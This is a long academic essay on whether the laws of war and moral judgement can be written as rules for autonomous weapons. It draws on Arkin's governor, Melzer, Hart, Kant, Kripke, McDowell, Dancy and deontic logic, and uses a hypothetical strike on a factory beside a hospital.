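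Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for buildings such as houses, schools and places of worship. Taken literally, "in case of doubt" would rule out nearly every attack, since some doubt almost always remains. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore read it as the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They suggest that software could add up evidence, so that a small body (possibly a child's) would lower the probability that someone is a fighter and a rifle would raise it. They also think an attacker may accept more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area. The governor's certainty thresholds, which people set before each mission, suit this reading well, but the treaty doesn't specify a number, such as 0.9 or 0.99.

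The hardest question of status is direct participation in hostilities. Under Article 51, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in the fighting. Neither the Geneva Conventions nor their protocols define this. The ICRC held five meetings of 40 to 50 legal experts between 2003 and 2008 to clarify it, and the result was Melzer (2009), *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. The guidance sets three conditions:

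- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- It causes that harm directly, in one causal step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- Its author designed it to support one side against the other.

This is about as close to a specification as the law gets, but it is not binding, and not all the experts agreed with it. Melzer warns that the guidance's examples cannot replace a careful assessment of the circumstances. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's approach with that of the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*. A programmer would have to choose between them, and the choice could decide whether the weapon shoots a particular person.

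Wood accepts that a machine may miss some participants, such as a lookout or a man directing mortar fire by phone. A conservative program would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence otherwise. It would attack people visibly using weapons against friendly forces or protected people, and Wood thinks these attacks are unlikely to hit anyone the law protects. That seems optimistic where many civilians carry guns. Melzer's third condition excludes self-defence against unlawful violence, such as a shopkeeper shooting at looters. But the shopkeeper may look like a fighter shooting at civilians, because an image of a man firing a rifle does not show why he is firing.

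### Hart's open texture

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that such cases keep appearing because general words have a core of settled meaning and a margin where their application is uncertain. He called this feature of rules "open texture". His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor.

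Hart thought more careful drafting could not remove the problem, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and their aims are partly unsettled. Until the case of the toy car arises, nobody has decided whether a child's fun matters more than a little peace in the park. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller added the case of a working army truck that veterans want to mount in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the rule may not have been meant to cover it.

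Article 52 defines a military objective by an object's contribution to military action and the advantage of attacking it. This definition has a similar core and margin. An enemy tank is close to the core, so a list of vehicle types would usually classify it correctly. Oil exports that pay for a war are in the margin. Schmitt and Thurnher report that the US Navy's handbook counts objects that sustain the war effort, including oil exports, as military objectives, and that this view is controversial. Two countries could therefore load different target lists into the same weapon and both believe they had encoded Article 52.

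A programmer can settle borderline cases in advance by defining the terms, as Arkin's team did for cultural landmarks. If "vehicle" means anything with wheels and a motor, a ban on vehicles includes a motorized toy car. But the definition also determines the outcome in cases that nobody had thought of.

Hart treated standards such as "due care" separately. Lawmakers use them deliberately when cases vary too much for a fixed rule, and leave people to work out afterwards what the standard required. "Feasible" and "excessive" belong in this group.

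### Schieman's three difficulties

*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) examines what a machine would need to follow the law of war. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, accepts Arkin's moral reason for wanting such machines but thinks the task is much harder than it looks.

The laws of war are hard to write as code partly because they vary so much. A computer instruction gives an exact condition and an exact action, such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right." A moral rule such as "treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without describing any of them. Laws of war fall all along this range. They also differ in whether they require, forbid or only permit an act. A machine has to represent all three types, but the governor did not.

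The meaning of a rule's words can also vary. Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, which could be a strict rule or restrict very little, depending on the standard of reasonableness. Schieman cites psychological research in which people's everyday use of "reasonable" followed social norms, which differ between communities. Today's language models handle such words far better than the systems of a few years ago, but lawyers themselves disagree about what is reasonable, and a model that understood the word as well as any lawyer would not resolve that disagreement.

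Schieman calls the last difficulty global reasoning, because a rule often depends on other rules and on its history. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". A 1956 US Army manual took this to ban putting a price on an enemy's head, which a reader could hardly guess from the sentence alone. The red cross emblem protects medical vehicles, but in some counter-insurgency campaigns the rules of engagement let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A program that checked only for the emblem would get a clear answer without considering why the emblem exists.

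Schieman has some sympathy for the idea that a machine may not need to follow the law, as long as it acts as the law requires. Engineers could then train it on examples of lawful conduct without writing down any rules. But Schieman objects that the machine might learn not to target civilians *other things being equal*, when the actual rule has no such qualification. Training might in effect produce a very large penalty instead of the hard constraint the law contains.

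### Feasible precautions

Article 57 requires only "feasible" precautions. Schmitt and Thurnher quote a common definition of feasible as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. For example, sending a surveillance drone ahead to look for civilians would not be feasible if the enemy would probably shoot it down and the better view was not worth the loss, or if the drone could save more civilians elsewhere. A program could calculate either risk, but how they compare depends on what else the army is doing that day.

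The governor handles precautions worse than any other part of the law. In the convoy simulation, it never tried the Hellfire missiles, though Article 57 would have required a commander at least to consider whether they could achieve the same result with less risk to the people in the taxi. The published algorithm also has no step for giving a warning or comparing one target with another. The following table compares the governor's rules with the law.

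| Subject | Governor | Law | The code is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural property | No attack near a landmark | No attack directed against protected heritage, with a waiver for imperative necessity | Stricter |
| Hospitals | No attack, and no structural damage | Protection can lapse after harmful acts and an ignored warning | Stricter |
| Doubt about a person | A certainty threshold | Treat the person as a civilian; no number given | Stricter or looser, depending on the threshold |
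| Choice of weapon | The first acceptable one | All feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm | Looser |
| Choice of target | Each target on its own | The least dangerous of several that offer a similar advantage | Looser |
| Warning | None | Effective advance warning, unless circumstances do not permit | Looser |
| Excessive harm | Any harm allowed at necessity 5 | Excessive harm unlawful, however important the target | Looser at level 5 |

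The code is stricter where the law names a kind of place and looser where the law requires a comparison. This is probably because a place is easy to put on a map, while finding the least harmful alternative requires a program to evaluate alternatives that nobody has listed.

### The reasonable commander

The proportionality rule appears in Articles 51 and 57, but no treaty defines its main word, "excessive". Schmitt and Thurnher note that proportionality is not a comparison of civilian deaths with soldiers' deaths.

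Computers already help forecast civilian harm. US forces use a procedure called the collateral damage estimation methodology, which predicts civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. An autonomous weapon could run something similar. But US forces use the result to decide how senior the officer approving the attack must be, and that officer still has to judge whether the harm is excessive.

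Military advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on the rest of the war. In one of Schmitt and Thurnher's examples, a strike on a command post would kill five civilians. The advantage is greater early in the war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so a strike that would be lawful early on might be unlawful later, even if it would kill the same number of civilians.

Lawyers deal with this by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. Part of this standard goes back to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he feared a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge, judging his decision by how the situation had looked to him. Under this standard, a strike that unpredictably causes fifteen deaths does not breach proportionality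 if the commander reasonably expected five and five would not have been excessive.

States have never agreed on a number for proportionality, and it is hard to see how they could, because lives and military advantage have no common unit. In 2000, a committee advising the war crimes prosecutor for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing campaign there. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably not give the two the same relative values, and that commanders from different countries would not always agree in close cases. It still recommended judging attacks by the standard of the "reasonable military commander". That standard can identify attacks that no reasonable commander would order, but between those and the plainly lawful attacks is a range in which reasonable commanders may decide differently.

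A weapon needs a single threshold, so somebody has to choose one from that range. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest setting a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target before launch. They think one civilian death would generally be reasonable for destroying an enemy tank in intense fighting. Software might later raise the limit for a group of tanks, because a group is a greater threat, or adjust it according to whether a tank is heading towards the front or away from it. When the war is going so well that destroying a tank does not justify any civilian deaths, the commander would not use a weapon with a fixed limit.

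This is more flexible than the governor's table, but people still have to choose the number and keep deciding whether it suits the war they are fighting.

### Can machines comply?

In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians, especially in modern conflicts, or understand people's intentions. It also thought programmers could not reproduce the human judgement that proportionality requires, and it called for a ban. Other supporters of a ban add that people have to interpret the rules of war afresh in each situation, unlike the rules of chess.

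In a reply to the report, Schmitt separates unlawful weapons from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but firing them at troops in open desert could have been lawful. Similarly, a weapon that could not tell civilians from soldiers could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes, as long as it stayed where there were no civilians. A weapon designed for use against people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not make that distinction.

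Schmitt and Thurnher add that the law should not demand more of machines than of people. People also make mistakes. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing. But Schmitt and Thurnher also think Article 57 would forbid an autonomous weapon whenever a human-controlled one could do the same job with less civilian harm and no significant extra risk to its operator.

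These replies refute the claim that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, but they do not show that anyone can write the law into a weapon. The weapon in the desert complies because its commander has sent it to a place without civilians, and it would comply just as well with no rules in its software. The two sides are closer on proportionality than their tone suggests. Schmitt and Thurnher thought machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage on their own soon, and expected people to keep making the decision by choosing when to launch and what limits to set. They differ from Human Rights Watch mainly in thinking that these human choices are enough.

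Wood goes further and argues that distinction applies to attacks, not weapons. In Wood's example, an enemy command centre in a city contains five to ten civilians, and proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms, but it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and so shoot three to five civilians. Wood argues that the commander must use the drone, because the attack is on the command centre in either case and the drone causes less harm.

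Whether the drone's mistakes violate Article 51 depends on what counts as one attack. For Wood, the attack is the commander's act of launching the drone, and everything the drone does afterwards is a process, like the flight of a shell. But if each shot is a separate attack, the secretary with the telephone was the object of one, which Article 51 forbids. Fewer civilian deaths overall cannot settle the question, because they do not justify violating the rule of distinction. Wood's view fits simple weapons, whose mistakes a commander can predict. It is less convincing for a machine that selects people one by one over several hours, because the commander knows roughly how many mistakes to expect but nothing about the people it will choose.

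### The factory strike, step by step

Most of these rules would apply to the drone ordered to bomb the weapons factory next to the hospital. Suppose it carries an ordinary guided bomb.

| Question | What a lookup could settle | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bomb a lawful weapon? | Its type, from a list of bans | Nothing further, for an ordinary bomb |
| Is the factory a military objective? | Whether it is on the approved target list | Whether it still makes weapons, and whether destroying it now would offer a definite advantage |
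| Is the hospital the target? | The aim point and the hospital's position | Nothing further, if the map is right |
| Who counts as a civilian? | Nobody's status for certain; a map shows only who is probably a patient | The status of the factory workers, or of someone with an unclear role |
| Has the commander taken all feasible precautions? | Blast radius, shift times, available bombs | Whether a delay, a smaller bomb or a warning is feasible |
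| How much civilian harm is likely? | An estimate from building types and usual occupancy | How many people are there this afternoon |
| Would the harm be excessive? | Whether the estimate exceeds a preset limit | Whether the limit is right |
| Should the drone call off the strike? | Whether a listed trigger has occurred | Whether an unlisted change matters |

A target list can depend on a good deal of judgement that the lookup doesn't show. If a factory has switched to making tractors since an officer approved it as a target, the lookup still returns "approved", although the factory probably no longer meets the definition of a military objective in Article 52.

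Whether the 200 workers on the day shift are direct participants in hostilities could change the answer far more than the six injured patients would. Melzer counts the production of weapons among the ways civilians have always contributed to the general war effort, which the guidance distinguishes from direct participation. On this view, the workers are civilians, and the commander must weigh their deaths. Someone who classed them as direct participants could leave them out of the calculation. A smaller uncertainty is whether wounded soldiers in the hospital belong in the calculation. Lawyers disagree about this because Article 51 refers to harm to civilians.

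Precautions might make the proportionality question much easier. Bombing between shifts at night could spare most of the workers, but the patients would still be in the hospital. A smaller bomb might spare the patients but leave half the machinery working. A warning would let people leave both buildings, but the enemy might also move the machinery or bring in air defences. Cutting the factory's power supply might stop production without a bomb landing near the hospital, but the same line might also supply the operating theatres. A program could compare these options if someone had listed them and supplied the forecasts. Someone would still have to decide how much production to leave running in order to spare the patients.

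Suppose the commander chooses the night strike, and the drone arrives to find buses unloading people at the factory gate. The attacker may have a duty to call off the strike. A rule that cancels the strike when more than 20 people are outside would cover this case, but it would miss a row of mattresses in the factory's loading bay, which might mean that the hospital has run out of room and moved some patients next door.

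## Can moral judgement be written down as rules at all?

The commander could add a rule to call off the strike if there are beds in the factory. The drone would then have to tell whether mattresses on a concrete floor count as beds, and its designers would have to wonder what else they had left out. Some philosophers think this work can never end because they reject codifiability, the idea that a finite set of rules can state correct moral judgement in full. Their arguments are a problem for rules that people write by hand, but they don't support the further conclusion, drawn by some critics of autonomous weapons, that no machine could ever exercise moral judgement.

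Three arguments against writing moral judgement down as rules often appear together. Immanuel Kant argued that applying a rule takes judgement, which further rules cannot supply. John McDowell argued that any moral code will sometimes give an answer that we can see is wrong. Jonathan Dancy argues that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. A person can accept one of these arguments without the others. Kant, for example, made the first argument but held that some duties have no exceptions.

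### Kant's regress

In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant defines judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. Someone might want a rule for doing that. But applying the new rule would take judgement too, and so would applying a rule about the new rule. The drone's designers could go through several rounds of this:

1. They forbid bombing a hospital. Is the factory's loading bay now part of one?
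2. They add that any place where patients stay overnight counts as a hospital. Are the people on the mattresses patients?
3. They add that a patient is anyone receiving medical care. Is a woman who holds a cup of water to a man's lips giving medical care?

Kant concluded that judgement is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician may know enough pathology to teach it and still fail to see that his own patient has the disease he lectures on. Kant thought that examples could sharpen judgement and called them its "go-cart", a wheeled frame that helps a toddler walk. He also warned that examples can accustom people to using rules as mere formulas.

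Kant, whose rules Powers, Singh and Olson hoped to automate, thought that applying a rule takes more than other rules. This problem arises in their programs when somebody has to describe the maxim.

But the regress of rules for applying rules affects people as much as machines. People do apply rules, so the regress must stop at something other than another rule. In Arkin's governor it stops at the certainty threshold, a number that the program does not interpret further. The regress therefore does not prevent a machine from acting on a rule, but the rule's wording cannot guarantee that the machine stops in the right place, so somebody has to check its verdicts case by case.

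MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, describes the same gap in engineering terms. Writing a program that turns a list of symptoms into a diagnosis is fairly easy, but making a machine see that a patient is in pain is much harder. MacIntosh finds this encouraging because it suggests that the "higher" functions of law and morality are the easiest to automate. Kant's example of the physician suggests a less hopeful conclusion, since recognising the case is the part that takes judgement. Machines have become far better at recognition since 2016, but mostly by training on examples, which is closer to Kant's idea of practice than to writing more rules.

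### Wittgenstein's pupil and Kripke's "quus"

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a more radical version of the problem. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil continues correctly to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. He has understood "add 2" as we would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000, and so on", and everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both rules.

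Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), applied this doubt to a person's own past. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant another operation, "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, you should have answered 5. Your earlier sums cannot refute the sceptic, because they fit both operations. You might say that your rule was to count two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can then ask what you meant by "counting".

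Kripke argued that this doubt applies even to computers, whose programs seem to fix every answer. His reasons were that real machines break down and have limited memory, and that a result counts as a malfunction only in relation to what the designer intended. For example, one common format for whole numbers can't hold anything above 32,767. A program that keeps adding 2 in this format will typically go from 32,766 to −32,768. Some programmers would call that a bug, while others use this kind of wraparound on purpose, although the machine behaves the same way in both cases.

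Wittgenstein thought that people can follow rules, and that they show their grasp of one in what they do and correct, without having to interpret it each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that if the argument shows a limit to principles, the limit applies wherever people use concepts or reason. That would leave the categorical imperative no worse off than the basic rules of logic, which Kantians could accept. Calculators add well despite quus, so the argument gives no special reason to doubt moral machines. It does suggest some caution about testing them, because a drone that passes a thousand simulated attacks may have learned a rule that differs from the intended one on the next attack.

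### McDowell's exceptions

Drawing on Wittgenstein, McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that however carefully someone drafts a moral code, cases will turn up where applying it mechanically strikes us as wrong.

Plato's *Republic* contains an old example. People should return what they borrow, but suppose a friend lends you a weapon, goes mad and then asks for it back. Nearly everyone agrees that you should keep it. You could add an exception for owners who are likely to hurt somebody, but it would also cover a sane woman who needs her weapon back to fend off a man attacking her child, and you should return hers. You could narrow the exception to owners who are likely to hurt somebody *wrongly*. This fits both cases, but only because it leaves the reader to decide what is wrong, which the code was supposed to do.

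Examples like this show that particular drafts fail, but not that every draft must. McDowell's own view is that a virtuous person knows what to do by being someone "who sees situations in a certain distinctive way", not by applying universal principles. Experience and upbringing develop this way of seeing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell's opponents reply that people can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar has rules. Wise people may similarly be following principles that they never consult and could not state.

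McDowell also argued that moral concepts such as cruelty are "shapeless". An insult, a beating and a long silence can all be cruel, yet they may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without a word like "cruel". That would be a serious problem for a programmer, who has to define cruelty in terms of things a sensor can detect. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that people learn such words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so the cases must share some pattern. They may be right, but a pattern that people can learn may still be too complicated to write down.

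### Dancy's changing reasons

Dancy's view is called particularism, and its opponents are called generalists. It rests on holism about reasons, the claim that the same fact can support a conclusion in one case, count against it in another and be irrelevant in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates holism with an object that looks red. Normally, its looking red is a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against doing it, but may count in favour if the aim is to protest against the law.

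For the drone, darkness could be a reason of this kind. Bombing at night is better if the factory works only by day, because the workers are at home, but worse if the hospital can move its patients to a shelter only in daylight. A generalist would answer that the real reason in both cases is the number of people the bomb would hurt, which always counts against a strike. Dancy doubts that this reply works everywhere. For example, pleasure usually makes an act better, but a torturer's enjoyment seems to make the torture worse.

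This dispute concerns two kinds of principle. Under an absolute principle, every act of some type is wrong overall. Under a contributory principle, some feature always counts against an act, but other features may outweigh it. A hard constraint is like an absolute principle. The philosopher W. D. Ross accepted contributory principles, such as one in favour of gratitude, but did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. Dancy thinks morality depends on neither kind.

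Holism alone does not rule out a written moral code. If context changes the force of a reason in a limited number of ways, a programmer can include them as conditions. For example, darkness favours the strike when the factory is empty at night, but counts against it when the patients cannot leave. Singh's two-place deontic logic and the non-monotonic logics that Powers and Ganascia discussed can represent rules like these. Kant's own theory arguably has this structure, because the happiness an act would bring counts in its favour only if the act is consistent with the categorical imperative.

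Dancy replies that if reasons behave in this way, any true principles would be "cosmic accidents". A programmer might accept such a principle if it were reliable, but without an explanation of why it holds, there would be little reason to trust it in a new kind of war.

Richard Holton defends a stronger version of the view. He accepts that a principle explains each moral truth but denies that any finite set of principles explains them all. He argues that a sound principle contains a hidden clause. For example, an act is wrong if it is a lie *and that's it*, meaning that no other principle overrides this one given the facts. A computer may misapply this clause, because many programs treat anything missing from their records as false. A drone running such a program, with no record of mattresses in the loading bay, would treat the clause as satisfied and bomb.

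### The anti-codifiability argument

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned these doubts into an objection to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They wanted an objection that better sensors and software could never remove. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
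2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, no machine can exercise moral judgement.
4. Anything that makes life-or-death decisions in war ought to exercise moral judgement.
5. Therefore, there is a serious moral reason not to use autonomous weapons for such decisions.

They accept that other considerations could outweigh this reason, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They have a separate objection, about whether a machine can act for the right reasons, which does not depend on codifiability.

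The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 1, 2 or 4.

### Premise 2: Is moral judgement uncodifiable?

Purves and colleagues support this premise by citing many philosophers, including McDowell and Dancy. They also cite people who believe in moral principles, such as Brad Hooker, who says that telling whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination. Hooker's point, which resembles Kant's regress, differs from the premise because it could be true even if there were a complete set of correct principles. The number of philosophers cited therefore makes the premise look better supported than it is.

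The most direct challenge comes from Ridge and McKeever, who argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that practical wisdom itself depends on principles. Their argument has roughly these steps:

- A person with practical wisdom can reliably tell what to do in a wide range of new situations.
- This is possible only if morality has enough of a pattern, with a finite number of considerations that can be reasons and a finite number of ways in which context can change their force.
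- A finite pattern of this kind can be stated as a set of principles.
- So if practical wisdom is possible, morality is codifiable.

This argument accepts Dancy's holism but reaches the opposite conclusion. Critics mostly attack the first two steps. Mark Schroeder objects that people gain knowledge in other areas without principles, and that the argument assumes unrealistically wide-ranging wisdom. Another reply, which seems to fit the wise people most of us have met, is that wisdom is a skill that works in many situations but can fail in entirely new ones.

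Ridge and McKeever do not claim that anyone has the full set of principles yet, so an engineer who starts work on a weapon tomorrow will have an incomplete list whichever side is right. The two sides disagree about whether the list could ever be finished.

Arandjelović argues in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'* that moral judgement is hard to write down as rules because people judge similar cases differently from one day to the next and disagree with each other. On this view, critics who demand a complete moral code from machines are asking more of them than of people.

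Inconsistency probably explains some of the difficulty, because no consistent set of rules can match contradictory verdicts. But it does not explain the example of the borrowed weapon, where most people agree about both cases and the rule still failed. The charge of a double standard is also weaker than it looks, because a soldier without a complete code can still notice that an order has led to something terrible, while a simple program that checks a list of rules cannot.

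### Premise 1: Does a machine need a written code?

Purves and colleagues defend this premise by arguing that computers follow step-by-step instructions. They cite Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that formal rules could not reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

The philosopher John Danaher objected that nobody needs to write out moral principles for a learning system, because programmers can give it a method for finding patterns in examples and let it learn from them. He added that a computer might one day copy the workings of a human brain, again without anyone stating the principles behind its judgements. Others have tried starting from virtues instead of rules. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), for example, uses a "virtue-theoretic framework".

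A more basic mistake in the premise is to confuse the instructions a computer runs with the moral outlook of the resulting system. A neural network's program consists largely of instructions to multiply and add numbers, which training has adjusted to fit examples. None of these instructions refers to cruelty or hospitals. As Schieman notes, a computer cannot disobey an instruction such as "write 0 and move the tape right". But it can carry out every instruction perfectly and still shoot a patient, so executing a program is not the same as following a moral rule. Arandjelović makes a similar point about people. Human brains obey the laws of physics, so if interpretation happens in brains, the fact that a system is mechanical cannot rule out its being able to interpret.

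A trained network is still a finite code, in the sense that its numbers and instructions would fit on a disk. But this is a second meaning of "codifiable", and the argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning.

| Meaning of "codifiable" | Premise 1: a machine with moral judgement requires it | Premise 2: moral judgement is not codifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Some program could produce the right verdicts | True | Not shown by Kant's, McDowell's or Dancy's argument |
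| People could write out a finite set of moral rules that gives the right verdicts | False, if a machine can learn judgement from examples | Plausible, but Ridge and McKeever dispute it |

Purves and colleagues could try to rescue the argument by saying judgement requires something else that machines lack, such as consciousness, a view they mention without adopting. But the argument would then depend on consciousness, and it would no longer matter whether moral judgement can be written down as rules.

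Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that machine learning does not solve the problem. Following Aristotle, they distinguish good habits from practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to work out what to do when habit and general principles are not enough. They grant, for the sake of argument, that training could give a machine the morals of a nice teenager, who means well and does the right thing in familiar situations. But they think it could never have practical wisdom, which is neither applying rules nor generalising from past cases. The rule for acting wisely, to do what a wise person would do, is short but gives a programmer nothing to implement.

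Their main example of a machine's limits is a choice between telling a hurtful truth and a kind lie. They argue that a learning system can only weigh honesty against kindness arbitrarily. One system they discuss is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained on 19 rules in 2022, which could not decide between conflicting rules. Sparrow is weak evidence about machines in general, and current chatbots readily weigh honesty against kindness when people ask them for advice. It is harder to establish whether they do so wisely, partly because philosophers disagree about what judgement is. O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism and particularism*, observes that both those who rely on judgement alone and those who combine it with principles have struggled to explain how judgement works.

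If Aristotle's account is correct, a system that only generalises from examples cannot have practical wisdom, however good its answers are. But this conclusion follows from how Groff and Symons define practical wisdom, and they would still need to show that wise people do something other than generalise very well from long experience.

### Premise 4: Does a weapon need moral judgement?

According to *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller rejects this kind of objection because it assumes that an autonomous weapon makes decisions at all. If the weapon only carries out a decision people have already made, it may need no more judgement than an artillery shell does. The article replies that machines still deserve scrutiny because they change what is left for people to decide. That seems right for the drone over the factory, since the commander decided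 on the strike but nobody has decided what to do about the mattresses.

Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, denies that a targeting decision is always morally flawed just because a machine makes it. In a passage that Arandjelović quotes, Burri argues that a conscientious officer can deploy a weapon only where it can identify "sufficient conditions" for permissible harm, so it would not have to replace soldiers in every situation. MacIntosh points out that nobody expects a police officer to be able to do the work of a judge and a legislator. A machine would likewise need only the part of morality its job requires.

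This is the best reply to premise 4, though it depends on finding sufficient conditions. Even "an enemy tank in the open desert" is not sufficient, because the crew may have climbed onto the turret to surrender, or friendly forces may have captured the tank that morning. A list of sufficient conditions has to exclude all such cases, so McDowell's problem comes back on a smaller scale. Burri's officer deals with it by choosing a time and place where exceptions are rare, and the weapon can do without moral judgement only because the officer used it in making that choice.

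### What remains against hand-written constraints

The argument does not cover all machines, but it still applies to Arkin's governor and to any other system whose designers write its moral rules in advance. If a rule uses moral words, such as "excessive" or "wrongly", the program needs something else to interpret them. The program can apply a rule written only in measurable terms, such as distances and certainty scores, but the result will probably be morally wrong in some cases. The governor's cemetery rule has this problem, since it protects any soldier who stands close enough to a grave.

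A person can notice when following a rule would be wrong and stop following it. MacIntosh, who supports automation, still thinks that knowing what law is includes knowing that you should sometimes break it. A hard constraint deliberately removes this option, which prevents a machine from making justified exceptions as well as excuses.

If moral judgement can't be fully written down as rules, how much that matters depends on how the rules fail. A prohibition that is too broad makes a drone hold fire when it could have attacked, which is usually the safer mistake, though not if the drone is the only thing protecting a town. A missing prohibition may let it bomb people it should have spared. The objection that moral judgement can't be codified is therefore fairly weak against using hand-written rules as extra limits on a weapon, but much stronger against treating an attack as acceptable because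 it breaks none of them.

There are also good reasons to write rules that everyone knows are incomplete. Generalists argue that principles protect people from special pleading, or bending moral judgements in their own favour without realising it. A commander who badly wants the factory destroyed may persuade himself that this hospital is an exception, and a rule he accepted months earlier makes that harder. Dancy answers that the cure for bad judgement is to look again at the case, as hard as one can. That is good advice for a philosopher, but a commander with ten minutes to decide may not have time to do it well.

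The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on particularism and generalism also mentions research in other fields that compares rules with expert judgement, much of which favours the rules. This is encouraging for generalists, but researchers can often check a forecast against what later happened, such as whether a patient fell ill again, while no later event can establish in the same way whether harm to six patients was "excessive".

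Rules can also make conduct easier to predict. If a drone may never drop a bomb within 500 feet of a hospital, everyone can work out what it will do. But the rule also protects an abandoned hospital that the enemy uses to store shells. An exception for abandoned hospitals would reduce mistakes of that kind, but the drone might then bomb a working hospital because its broken windows and lack of electricity made it look abandoned.

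## What does a hard constraint do when rules conflict or facts are uncertain?

A hard constraint gives a clear answer when the machine can tell which actions break no rule and at least one of them is available. For cases where two rules conflict, the designers must also give the machine a ranking, an exception or a default action in advance. When the facts are uncertain, a rule against any risk of a wrongful killing forbids almost every strike, but a rule that allows a small risk per strike can permit a large total risk over a campaign.

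### Two obligations that clash

Suppose the drone has orders to destroy the factory tonight because the factory's weapons will hit a town tomorrow. It also has a rule never to drop a bomb within 500 feet of a hospital, and there is a hospital 300 feet from the factory, so it cannot obey both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* shows how two standard principles of deontic logic turn any such conflict into a contradiction. Let A be destroying the factory and B be keeping every bomb at least 500 feet from the hospital.

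1. The drone has both rules, so OA and OB.
2. Doing B makes A impossible, so B guarantees ¬A.
3. If one thing guarantees another and the first is obligatory, so is the second. Since B is obligatory, O¬A.
4. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Since A is obligatory, ¬O¬A.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other.

A program that reasons in this logic could then prove anything, including that it must bomb the hospital. Dropping the principle in line 4 removes the contradiction but makes little practical difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that a single dilemma in the usual systems still makes every act both obligatory and forbidden.

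Checking the rules for consistency beforehand may not reveal the clash. The philosopher Ruth Marcus suggested calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world where people could obey all of them in all circumstances. The drone's two rules pass this test, since there could be a world where nobody builds a factory near a hospital. Singh did much the same kind of check by using Nitpick to find a model in which all the axioms were true. A similar result for the drone's rules would not show that they never clash in practice.

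### Rankings, exceptions and contexts

The first systems of deontic logic ruled out conflicts between norms, as Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues point out in *Deontic Logic* (2013). Some later systems allow conflicts and use a ranking to decide which rule prevails. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) write each obligation as a "weak constraint", which the program may break if it cannot satisfy them all. Each constraint has a level and a weight. For each option, the program adds up the weights of the constraints broken at the highest level, and it prefers the option with the lowest total. It compares totals at lower levels only to break ties.

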